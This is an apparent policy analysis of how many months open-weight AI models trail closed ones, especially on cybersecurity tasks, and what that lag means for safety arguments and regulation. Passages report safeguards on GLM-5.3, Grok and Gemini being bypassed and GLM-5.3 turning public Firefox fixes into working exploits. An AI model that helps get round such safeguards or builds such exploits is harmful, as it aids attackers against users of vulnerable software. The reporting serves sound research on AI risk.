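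The reversal is in the medians, but the lag depends on the best models. The best open-weight model and the best closed one are within 0.04 of each other on every new score. The medians also depend on which models are in each group. The open-weight group includes several small models, such as GPT-OSS-20B, and three of the seven closed models belong to the GPT-5.6 family.

### What accounts for the spread

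Two further results cover the months before GLM-5.2. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes a study that, like METR's, ranks tasks by how long they take people. The study included 291 new tasks, with time estimates based on the work of ten security professionals, and put GLM-5, from February, 5.7 months behind closed models. By contrast, Dual Use's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older, on ten private scenarios based on flaws its authors had found themselves. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but GLM-5.1 is unlikely to have seen the answers.

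The table lists the estimates. An asterisk marks a lag that the evaluator did not state but that can be worked out from published scores and release dates.

| Evaluator or source | Published in 2026 | Open-weight model | Task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4o4 AI | Spring | GLM-5 | Tasks timed with professionals | 5.7 months |
| Dual Use | Spring | GLM-5.1 | Ten private scenarios | At most 2 months* |
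| AISI | July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 single tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Over 7 months* |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 70 single tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Exploits and puzzles | 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July | Kimi K3 | Exploits | At least 3 months* |
| Z.ai, in *GLM-5.3* | August | GLM-5.3 | Finding known flaws | None |
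| Fasano and colleagues | September | GLM-5.3 | Exploits | 4 to 5 months behind a restricted model* |
| Japan's institute, in 日本時事新聞 | October | GLM-5.3 | Exploits | At most 4 months* |
| Irregular, in Pogorelec | October | GLM-5.3 | Multi-stage attacks | Up to 8.5 months* |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Composite of security tests | 6 to 7 months |

The lag depends most on the type of task. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on single tasks and on the network in the same study, and the two lags differed by almost three months. The estimates for GLM-5.3 vary even more, from no lag at finding known flaws to perhaps eight and a half months at multi-stage attacks. Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so one would expect a short lag there. Running a long attack also takes planning and recovery from mistakes, which practice at finding flaws may not improve much.

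Barry's figure is harder to explain. GLM-5.3 is stronger than GLM-5.2, but its lag on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the ECI for security, is longer than the four months that AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2. One reason may be that the index covers more than exploit building, where GLM-5.3 improved most. Another may be that closed models advanced in jumps. AISI describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as among the largest jumps it has seen. An open-weight model released at the end of August might be better than the closed models of February but worse than GPT-5.5. Its lag would be nearly seven months if measured from the last closed model it had overtaken, but about four if measured from the first one still ahead of it.

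The best estimate is that an open-weight model released in the summer of 2026 trails closed models by four months on single security tasks. For attacks that a model has to carry out from start to finish on its own, seven months is a safer estimate, but it is based on far fewer tests.

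## Forecasting when a capability becomes freely available

The simplest way to forecast when people will be able to download an ability is to add the usual lag to the release date of the first closed model that had it:

expected date = release of the closed model + usual lag

If a closed model comes out on 1 March and open-weight models usually trail by four months, the forecast is that an open-weight model will match it on 1 July. This works only if the lag is stable, but on the ECI it ranged from about one month to more than eight between July 2024 and July 2026. The forecast also assumes that the index tracks the ability in question. A lag measured mostly on mathematics and programming is a poor guide to when open-weight models will give good medical advice. Finally, a developer with a good enough model has to choose to publish its weights.

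### Published lags make forecasts too early

Even with a stable lag, the formula tends to give a date that is too early because published lags are backward-looking. A forecast requires the time between a particular closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that surpasses it.

Kimi K2.6's lag on the ECI was five months, measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro. But it was also the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, which had come out 8.4 months earlier. Someone who began waiting in August 2025 for an open-weight model at GPT-5's level would therefore have waited 8.4 months. That is 3.4 months longer than the measured lag because GPT-5 came out 3.4 months before Gemini 3 Pro.

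The table gives the wait for four leading closed models, worked out from the scores that Epoch AI published in May and September 2026.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight model to pass it on the ECI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8.2 months |
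| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.7 months |

All four waits are longer than the average lags Epoch AI reported, which were three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's tie rule. If Kimi K2.5 counts as level with GPT-5, which scored 1.8 points higher, the wait for GPT-5 falls to 5.7 months. The waits get shorter down the table, but this is weak evidence of a trend because one strong model, Kimi K3, ended two of them on the same day.

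### Two forecasts and Claude Mythos Preview

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in coding by 8 to 12 months. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, replied that the lag was about four months.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can be used to test both figures. The test is a little unfair to the two people, who were discussing coding in general, because the model was best known for its strength in computer security. But writing an exploit is a kind of programming, and evaluators later compared an open-weight model directly with Mythos Preview, which is rare.

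Counting from Anthropic's announcement, Naam's four-month estimate puts an open-weight match in August 2026, and Mollick's range puts it between December 2026 and April 2027. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, between four and five months after the announcement. Naam's figure was right almost to the month if GLM-5.3 counts as a match, which depends on the test used.

| What counts as a match | First open-weight match | Nearer forecast |
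|---|---|---|
| Similar results on narrow bug-finding tests | GLM-5.2, June | Naam's, though too late |
| At least the same score for finding known flaws (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3, August | Naam's |
| At least the same score for building exploits, with three tries | GLM-5.3, August | Naam's |
| The same, with one try | None by October | Mollick's, if a match comes by April |
| The same level on a composite of security tests | None by October | Mollick's, if a match comes by April |
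| Completing long network attacks as often | No published result for GLM-5.3 | Unknown |

The first row has the weakest support. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, citing tests by Semgrep among other evidence. But the Semgrep scores that eWeek listed compare GLM-5.2 with ordinary setups of Claude Code, so they can't show that it matched Mythos Preview.

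The CyberGym result is firmer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Mythos Preview, released two months later, scored 83% according to *Section 3*, an online copy of the security results in Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a new model). Open-weight models took under five months to match that 16-point jump, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5%, although the best models now score about the same on CyberGym.

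GLM-5.3 beat Mythos Preview's score on exploit building only when CAISI counted the best of three tries. The composite is less favourable to Naam, because in October Barry found GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months before it. Those models date from about February, and Mythos Preview came out in April.

Anthropic also improved Mythos Preview after announcing it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version completed AISI's simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether "Mythos Preview" refers to the April or the May version.

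The name "Mythos" caused more confusion in August, when eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compared GLM-5.3 with the stronger Mythos 5, from June, which was far ahead at exploiting flaws. A reader who mistook Mythos 5 for the April model would have thought Naam had plainly lost on exploits, when the real result was close.

The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. SemiAnalysis assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic had finished training Mythos in mid-February. GLM-5.3 took more than six months from that date. That is the right count for measuring how long Anthropic had the ability before the public did, but Mollick and Naam were presumably talking about released models.

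Naam's figure was more accurate for the particular skills that Z.ai trained for. Mollick's may still prove more accurate for attacks that a model has to run from start to finish. For coding in general, public benchmarks show lags of about six months or less, which is closer to Naam's figure, but private tests show lags of 8 to 10 months, which would fit Mollick's range.

Adding AISI's measured lag of four to seven months to April 2026 gives a window of August to November, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview in August. But AISI had sensibly warned in July that its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. A forecaster who assumed that open-weight models would follow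 the old trend, with the lag AISI measured, would have added those seven months and predicted a match between March and June 2027.

### Turning conflicting estimates into a range

A forecaster should first define what would count as an open model matching a closed one, including the test, the version of the closed model and the number of tries. The forecaster needs this definition to choose among published lags, rather than simply average them, and to score the forecast later.

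A forecast should use the lag from the measure closest to the capability in question. For a long network attack, AISI's simulated network is better evidence than its short tasks, even though there are more of them. Using CAISI's general lag for GLM-5.2 in a security forecast would have added two months without justification.

The next step is to correct the lag for known biases, which means guessing their size. Public tests probably understate the lag by a month or two, and private tests probably overstate it somewhat. A lag measured from the next closed model up is also shorter than the wait for an open-weight model to match a named closed one, by at least the time between two closed leaders. SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, so adding about two months is reasonable.

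Many of the published figures also come from the same data. Raschka and yaroslavvb both used indices from Artificial Analysis, and Mozilla drew partly on Epoch AI. In Fast Company Middle East, the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre cited Epoch AI's research in putting the gap at three to six months. A comment on *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* points out that Epoch AI's results closely match those of Artificial Analysis. That agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent confirmation to the extent that both indices use the same tests.

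For example, suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company releases a closed model that sets a record on long, unfamiliar programming jobs, and we want to forecast when an open-weight model will match its score on a private test. The corrections in the table are rough judgements.

| Group of sources | Starting figure | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis data | 3 months | +2 for the wait, +1.5 for public tests | 6.5 months |
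| Waits on the ECI | 8 months | +1 for public tests | 9 months |
| Private tests in *How far behind are open models?* | 9 months | −1 for hosting and testing faults | 8 months |

The private-test figure needs no extra months for the wait, because *How far behind are open models?* already measures the time from the first closed model to the first open-weight model at each fixed score. The private tests are also the most relevant to the question, so they get double weight. The average is (6.5 + 9 + 8 + 8) / 4, or about eight months, which gives the beginning of September 2027. A plain average of seven published figures (3, 3.4, 4, 4.4, 4.5, 5 and 9 months) is 4.8 months, which would have given late May. Six of those seven figures come from Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI, or from people using their data.

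The three results are within three months of each other, but the forecast needs a much wider range because both open and closed models advance in jumps. DeepSeek R1 and GLM-5.3 show that an open model can match or nearly match a closed one in a little over four months, so the range should start around the beginning of May 2027. If the invented model is as far ahead of its trend as Mythos Preview was, and no open developer makes a jump, the wait could be 8 + 7 = 15 months, until April 2028. The forecast is therefore May 2027 to April 2028, with September 2027 the most likely month. It should also allow a separate chance, perhaps one in ten, that nobody who can match the model publishes the weights.

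### Compute

Open-weight models are surprisingly close to closed ones, given the gap in spending on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

As a rough calculation, suppose the leading laboratories quadruple their computing power every year. If capability depended only on computing power, a developer with a tenth as much would be 20 months behind. A lag of six months would correspond to having half as much, so a developer that has a tenth but lags by only six months must be making up the remaining factor of five in some other way.

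Epoch AI considers several ways followers could catch up with leaders. Followers can invent more efficient methods, as DeepSeek has, but testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, and richer laboratories also employ excellent researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Followers can also copy a leader's methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months despite limited public information. But leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their models.

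Copying also takes time. In Epoch AI's example, a developer learns a rival's method on the day of release but needs three months to train a new model, and the rival moves on in the meantime. That would make three months the minimum lag, but a developer may be able to move faster by improving a model it already has. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than nine weeks after publishing GLM-5.2's weights.

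Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't fully catch up. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because export controls limit China's access to chips and Chinese chipmakers are behind. Smuggled chips and rented foreign computers could help Chinese developers. The leaders could also increase their lead faster if their own models speed up their research, since they have the computing power to run more of them.

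### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed explanation for how followers keep up. American companies complained about it publicly in 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well.

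Epoch AI says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that are enough to distil DeepSeek R1. Training on R1's answers raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, where R1 itself scored 79.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version reached only 28.9%, so distillation can't transfer all of a large model's abilities to a tiny one. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power followers need severalfold, but not tenfold.

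Lambert wrote in February that constant distillation probably explains much of how open developers keep up, but that it matters less now that models learn more from their own trial and error. Interconnects later predicted that a change such as new regulation of distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

This disagreement greatly affects a forecast. If distillation saves a factor of three, ending it would add more than nine months to the lag at the fourfold growth assumed above. If Lambert is right, ending it would add much less.

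GLM-5.3 fits Lambert's view better. Only selected defenders could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai had little opportunity to distil it, and Axios reported that Z.ai let its model practise security tasks in controlled environments. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Z.ai could have learned something from GPT-5.5, which was on sale from late April and, according to some of the sceptics Epoch AI describes, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. Z.ai says the ability developed faster than it had expected, so even the developer might have forecast the date badly.

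### Data, users and money

Closed labs often buy new training environments before their followers can afford them. If the price falls, the lag on that kind of work should shrink after a delay, and the forecast lag should be shorter for an established market such as programming than for a new one such as legal work. But Lambert wrote in February that purchased data, user data and computing power were all giving closed labs surprisingly small advantages.

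He expects users to become a bigger advantage for closed laboratories. People give Claude Code and Codex real problems from their jobs, and their corrections show where the model fails. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area where closed laboratories could dominate, possibly by training directly on user feedback. Open developers have users too, but they get no data from a company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers, and that privacy is one of the attractions of open weights.

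Funding trouble at Chinese developers could lengthen the lag. Lambert expected any such trouble to affect their models three to nine months later, so the effects of trouble that began in December 2026 would appear between March and September 2027. Z.ai showed little sign of funding trouble during the summer. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that the company's shares had risen more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June. They fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3.

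### Decisions to withhold weights

A developer can match a closed model without making the ability freely available. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks, which hardly affects a forecast measured in months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

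If Z.ai had adopted the permanent approach, the exploit forecast would have been badly wrong. Kimi K3, which had the next-best published ExploitBench score among open-weight models, was far below Mythos Preview. One company's decision therefore determined whether the lag was under five months or much longer. A forecast is more reliable when several developers are close to the required level, because any one of them can make the capability freely available.

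Companies' decisions about whether to release model weights are hard to predict. Meta's chief executive published an essay in July 2024 calling open models the way forward, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first. Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Baidu, however, published weights after DeepSeek R1 that it had once meant to keep closed.

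### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind. Llama 3.1 405B had taken around 16 months to match the original GPT-4. These figures measured past lags, but people also use them to guess what comes next. The TIME article looked ahead to Meta's Llama 4, which disappointed. DeepSeek's R1 came much closer, reaching several of o1-preview's scores in 4.3 months.

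For most closed models released after October 2025, the one-year figure would have given better forecasts than the three-month average lag that Epoch AI had measured by then. The shorter lag had made the one-year figure seem obsolete. The table shows each figure's error in forecasting the waits on the ECI.

| Closed model | Actual wait | Error of a 12-month forecast | Error of a 3-month forecast |
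|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.4 months | 2.6 months too late | 6.4 months too early |
| GPT-5 | 8.4 months | 3.6 months too late | 5.4 months too early |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.2 months | 3.8 months too late | 5.2 months too early |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.7 months | 6.3 months too late | 2.7 months too early |

This doesn't make the three-month measurement wrong, but it is the wrong quantity to add to the release date of a new closed model.

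Lambert's February forecast that the lag would stay at six to nine months was more accurate. On the ECI, open-weight models took six to nine months to match GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and just under six to match Claude Opus 4.6. On the Artificial Analysis indices, they caught up sooner than forecast.

The most precise forecast comes from Dborin (2026), who in *Prediction* fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a co-founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't believe this forecast. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

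On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind closed models on the Progress Index. The trend line's forecast was wrong, which justified Dborin's doubts, but the flat average of five months was also too long by that measure.

Straight-line forecasts of when the lag will reach zero are very sensitive to their last data point. In the series by yaroslavvb, the lag falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. If the line instead ends at GLM-5.2, which came out less than two months later with a lag of 3.4 months, it reaches zero around the end of March 2027. Extended past zero, either line would predict that open-weight models lead by a growing margin, which no known cause of the shrinking lag would explain.

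Developers' own plans are sometimes more useful than a trend. According to *China's new open-source model*, a summary of an Axios story from June, Z.ai intended to release an open model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable by the end of 2026. Moonshot released one first, by at least one measure. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index when its weights came out in November. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1.

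## Safety arguments that depend on the length of the lag

Four common arguments about AI safety depend on assumptions about how quickly open-weight models catch up: that closed access gives defenders time to prepare, that publishing one more set of weights adds little risk, that restraint by the leading laboratories brings only a short delay, and that rules that cover only closed models achieve little. Each argument depends on a different kind of lag, and whether overestimating or underestimating that lag does more damage varies between them.

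### Time to prepare

While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, their developers can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, and defenders can use the same models to fix weaknesses. AISI calls this interval preparation time and estimates from its security tests that it lasts four to seven months. The relevant lag runs from the day defenders get the closed model to the day anyone can download one that matches it at the skill attackers would use.

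Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of the idea so far. Anthropic gave it to about 50 partners in April through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after the announcement. When Fasano and colleagues simulated attackers, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

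Finding flaws was quicker than getting them fixed. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can install the update. Each flaw therefore takes about two months, if someone verifies and reports it at once. A three-month window leaves one month for searching, a seven-month window leaves five, and a twelve-month window leaves ten.

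In practice, people couldn't verify and report the flaws immediately. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of those flaws had patches. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) checked the records again when the project was almost five months old, around the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, of which maintainers had received fewer than 10%. Its public ledger marked 202 as fixed, although its dashboard gave 421.

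Even the higher number works out to only 84 fixes a month. The ledger listed about 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. At that rate, maintainers would fix 11% of them in three months, 26% in seven and 44% in twelve. This projection is crude, since fixes tend to arrive late in the process and many findings may not matter. Of the flaws that maintainers assessed, they rated 51% as serious, while Claude had rated 92% as serious. Another caveat is that Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities. But three months would still be too short for volunteer projects after any plausible correction.

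Organisations that control their own code do much better, and even a three-month window is useful to them. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. Similar attacks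 on Chrome failed.

Firefox and Chrome send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 worked faster than that. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. That is probably a better use of a short window than trying to clear the whole backlog, because a faster update process keeps protecting users after the window closes.

Overestimating the lag is worse than underestimating it. A hospital that plans for twelve months and gets five will still be running vulnerable software when attackers can download the tools. If it plans for three months and gets seven, it wastes some money and perhaps rushes a few updates. Theft of a closed model's weights can also end the lag early, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

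### Whether one more release adds risk

Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If people can already download an equally capable model, a developer can reasonably say that publishing weights changes little. Marginal risk therefore depends mainly on how much better the new model is at the dangerous task than the best earlier open-weight model. The gap between the new model and closed models matters too, but less, because developers of closed models can monitor users and refuse requests.

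Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared them with closed and open models that already existed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, summarises the results. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's updated R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, scored about the same. OpenAI also retrained copies of its models for harmful use and reported that these stayed below its threshold for high capability.

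The case for release was therefore fairly strong. Judging by this test, a malicious user would have gained almost nothing by switching from Kimi K2 to gpt-oss. But the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a model no better than those already available was still far from harmless. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add some new biological capability. Similar scores on one test can't rule that out, because two models with equal knowledge of laboratory work may differ in how well they guide a beginner through it.

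Bengio and colleagues object that small increases can add up to a large one. In the Japanese institute's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 scored 31 points more than GLM-5.2, a large increase. If five developers had instead each improved on the last by six points, the total would have been almost the same, but each could have truthfully said that its own release added little.

The problem is that the baseline rises with every release. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with the models people could download a year earlier, or by setting a fixed level of ability above which it won't publish weights. Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on any baseline.

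If a single release brings open-weight models fully level with closed ones, the general lag determines how much it adds. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the ECI, it would add 3.5 points if the lag were three months, 8 at seven months and 14 at twelve. The marginal-risk argument is therefore decent at three months but poor at twelve, when people who can use only downloaded models would gain a year of progress in one day.

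Underestimating this difference is worse than overestimating it, because the developer may publish something far more dangerous than anything available and can't take the weights back. A developer that overestimates the difference holds back a useful model, but it can still publish that model next month.

It is also doubtful that an ability is "already available" if closed models refuse to provide it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive security and sensitive biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the security test. Other closed models are easier to misuse. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Publishing the weights of a model as capable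 as Opus 4.7 would therefore add more risk than publishing those of a model as capable as Grok 4.5, even if both had the same index score.

### How much time restraint buys

If a leading laboratory withholds a model, others will eventually publish something similar, so withholding it delays the danger only by the length of the lag. The relevant lag is the time it takes an open-weight model to pass that particular closed model, which was about six to nine months on the ECI. Critics who say restraint delays the danger by only three or four months are mostly using the average lag instead.

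For a company that restricts a model on its own, closed rivals may matter more than open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restrictions still limited access to Mythos Preview, but from then on the public could buy a strong competing model with OpenAI's safeguards.

If only closed laboratories pause development, open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed, could reach the frontier. Suppose all the closed laboratories stop for six months and open developers carry on at their usual pace. With a lag of twelve months, the closed laboratories would still be six months ahead at the end. With seven they would be one month ahead, and with three the best open-weight model would have led for three months. Open developers might slow down too if they depend heavily on copying closed models, in which case they would gain less ground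 than this calculation suggests.

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the release-date lag isn't enough to judge a decision to withhold a model. It also matters how long each group needs to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft, distillation or another developer's release, and how long it then takes to turn that model into a working attack or defence. Defenders have to install a patch before it protects them, and attackers with a good model still have to choose a target and get in.

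Commey's mathematical model includes a case in which selected defenders get the closed model first and the public gets the weights after a time τ. Defenders finish deploying protection at an average rate μ, and determined attackers find a substitute at an average rate λ. The chance that a defender finishes before both the attackers and the public release is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

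The fraction gives the defender's chance of beating the attackers if the developer never released the weights. The bracket lowers that chance because the head start ends at τ. A rival open-weight model that matched the developer's would end the head start just as the developer's own release would, so the lag can stand in for τ. The table gives the chance for three lags. Commey's baseline assumption is that defenders need 4.8 months on average and attackers need 12.6.

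| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 57% | 76% | 80% |
| 4.8 months (baseline) | 12.6 months | 42% | 63% | 70% |
| 12 months | 12.6 months | 20% | 35% | 44% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% |

In the baseline, lengthening the lag from three months to seven raises the defenders' chance by 21 percentage points, and lengthening it from seven to twelve adds only 7. The last row is based on Commey's example of slow defenders and quick attackers. A longer lag hardly helps there, because the attackers don't wait for open weights. Faster deployment would help far more. With a three-month lag, defenders who need three months to deploy instead of twelve almost triple their chance.

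These percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Commey chose the rates instead of estimating them from data, and lists them among six quantities that nobody has measured. The formula also unrealistically lets some defenders finish on the first day. Commey's rate for attackers already includes other developers' releases, so using the lag for τ counts that route twice and makes the chances somewhat too low.

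The full model also weighs the benefits of access, casual misuse and irreversible harm. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The best policy was publishing weights with safeguards in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. Widening the range of assumptions raised the share for permanent control to 32%, so the shares reflect the choice of assumptions more than they show which policy is right.

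Evidence on how long attackers take is limited. The hosting company Donweb's article *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Lambert's observation on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. The observation is weak evidence of safety, since victims rarely learn which model wrote an exploit and a month is short, but it fits the view that attackers also need time after downloading a model.

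Underestimating the lag is the worse mistake when a laboratory is considering whether to withhold a model, because the laboratory might decide that withholding it is pointless and release something that would otherwise have stayed out of attackers' hands for half a year. For a long pause in development, overestimating the lag is worse, because the laboratories could lose the lead without noticing in time.

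### What open developers have held back

Some open developers have also shown restraint. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, Axios reported. In Commey's baseline, a two-week head start gives a defender about a 9% chance of finishing in time. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Z.ai also meant to use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic later bypassed those safeguards easily.

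Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But Kimi K3 had scored only 33% about three months earlier, and at that rate of improvement, 9.5 points is less than three weeks of progress. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

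Unlike a delay, leaving material out of training may give lasting protection. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also damage useful abilities. That finding is about filtering in general and doesn't show how well Moonshot's version will resist retraining. A determined group could try to restore the missing knowledge, and nothing stops another developer from publishing a model that has it.

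### Rules that cover only closed models

In August, the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the security risks of certain closed frontier models, but according to The Next Web, it didn't cover open ones. Critics say a short lag makes such rules nearly useless. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare, chiefly by improving their own security, for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

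A rule of this kind controls a new ability for as long as the lag lasts, but it can also shorten the lag. If a government takes two months to review each closed model before release and open developers face no review, a three-month lead over open-weight models shrinks to one month. A seven-month lead shrinks to five, and a twelve-month lead to ten. With a three-month lead, closed developers would lose most of their commercial advantage and the government would gain very little control, so the critics have a good case. With a twelve-month lead, developers would lose much less of that advantage, and the government would control the newest abilities for most of a year.

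People who defend these rules reply that matching a benchmark score is far from having the ability in practice. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, says in Axios's *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast data needed to compete at the frontier. Large open-weight models are also hard to run. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. That rules out the desktop computer in Lawfare's example for now.

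Hardware is a weaker barrier than this suggests, because attackers can pay someone else to run the model. They need their own 64 chips mainly if they need complete privacy. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and none blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

The defenders' better argument is that closed models may have their longest lead in the most dangerous capabilities. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on simulated network attacks and by four on single security tasks. KrASIA likewise describes GLM-5.3's progress as limited to a narrower set of capabilities. A rule aimed at models that can run a whole attack on their own would therefore control that ability for longer than the general lag implies.

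A short lag is also an argument for applying safety rules to open-weight models, the opposite of Lawfare's policy. The European Union's code of practice recommends safety measures for both open and closed models before release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose deciding how openly to release each model from evidence about its risks. They point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Such rules would be hard to enforce because, as Commey notes, American chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and Chinese rules can't recall copies abroad.

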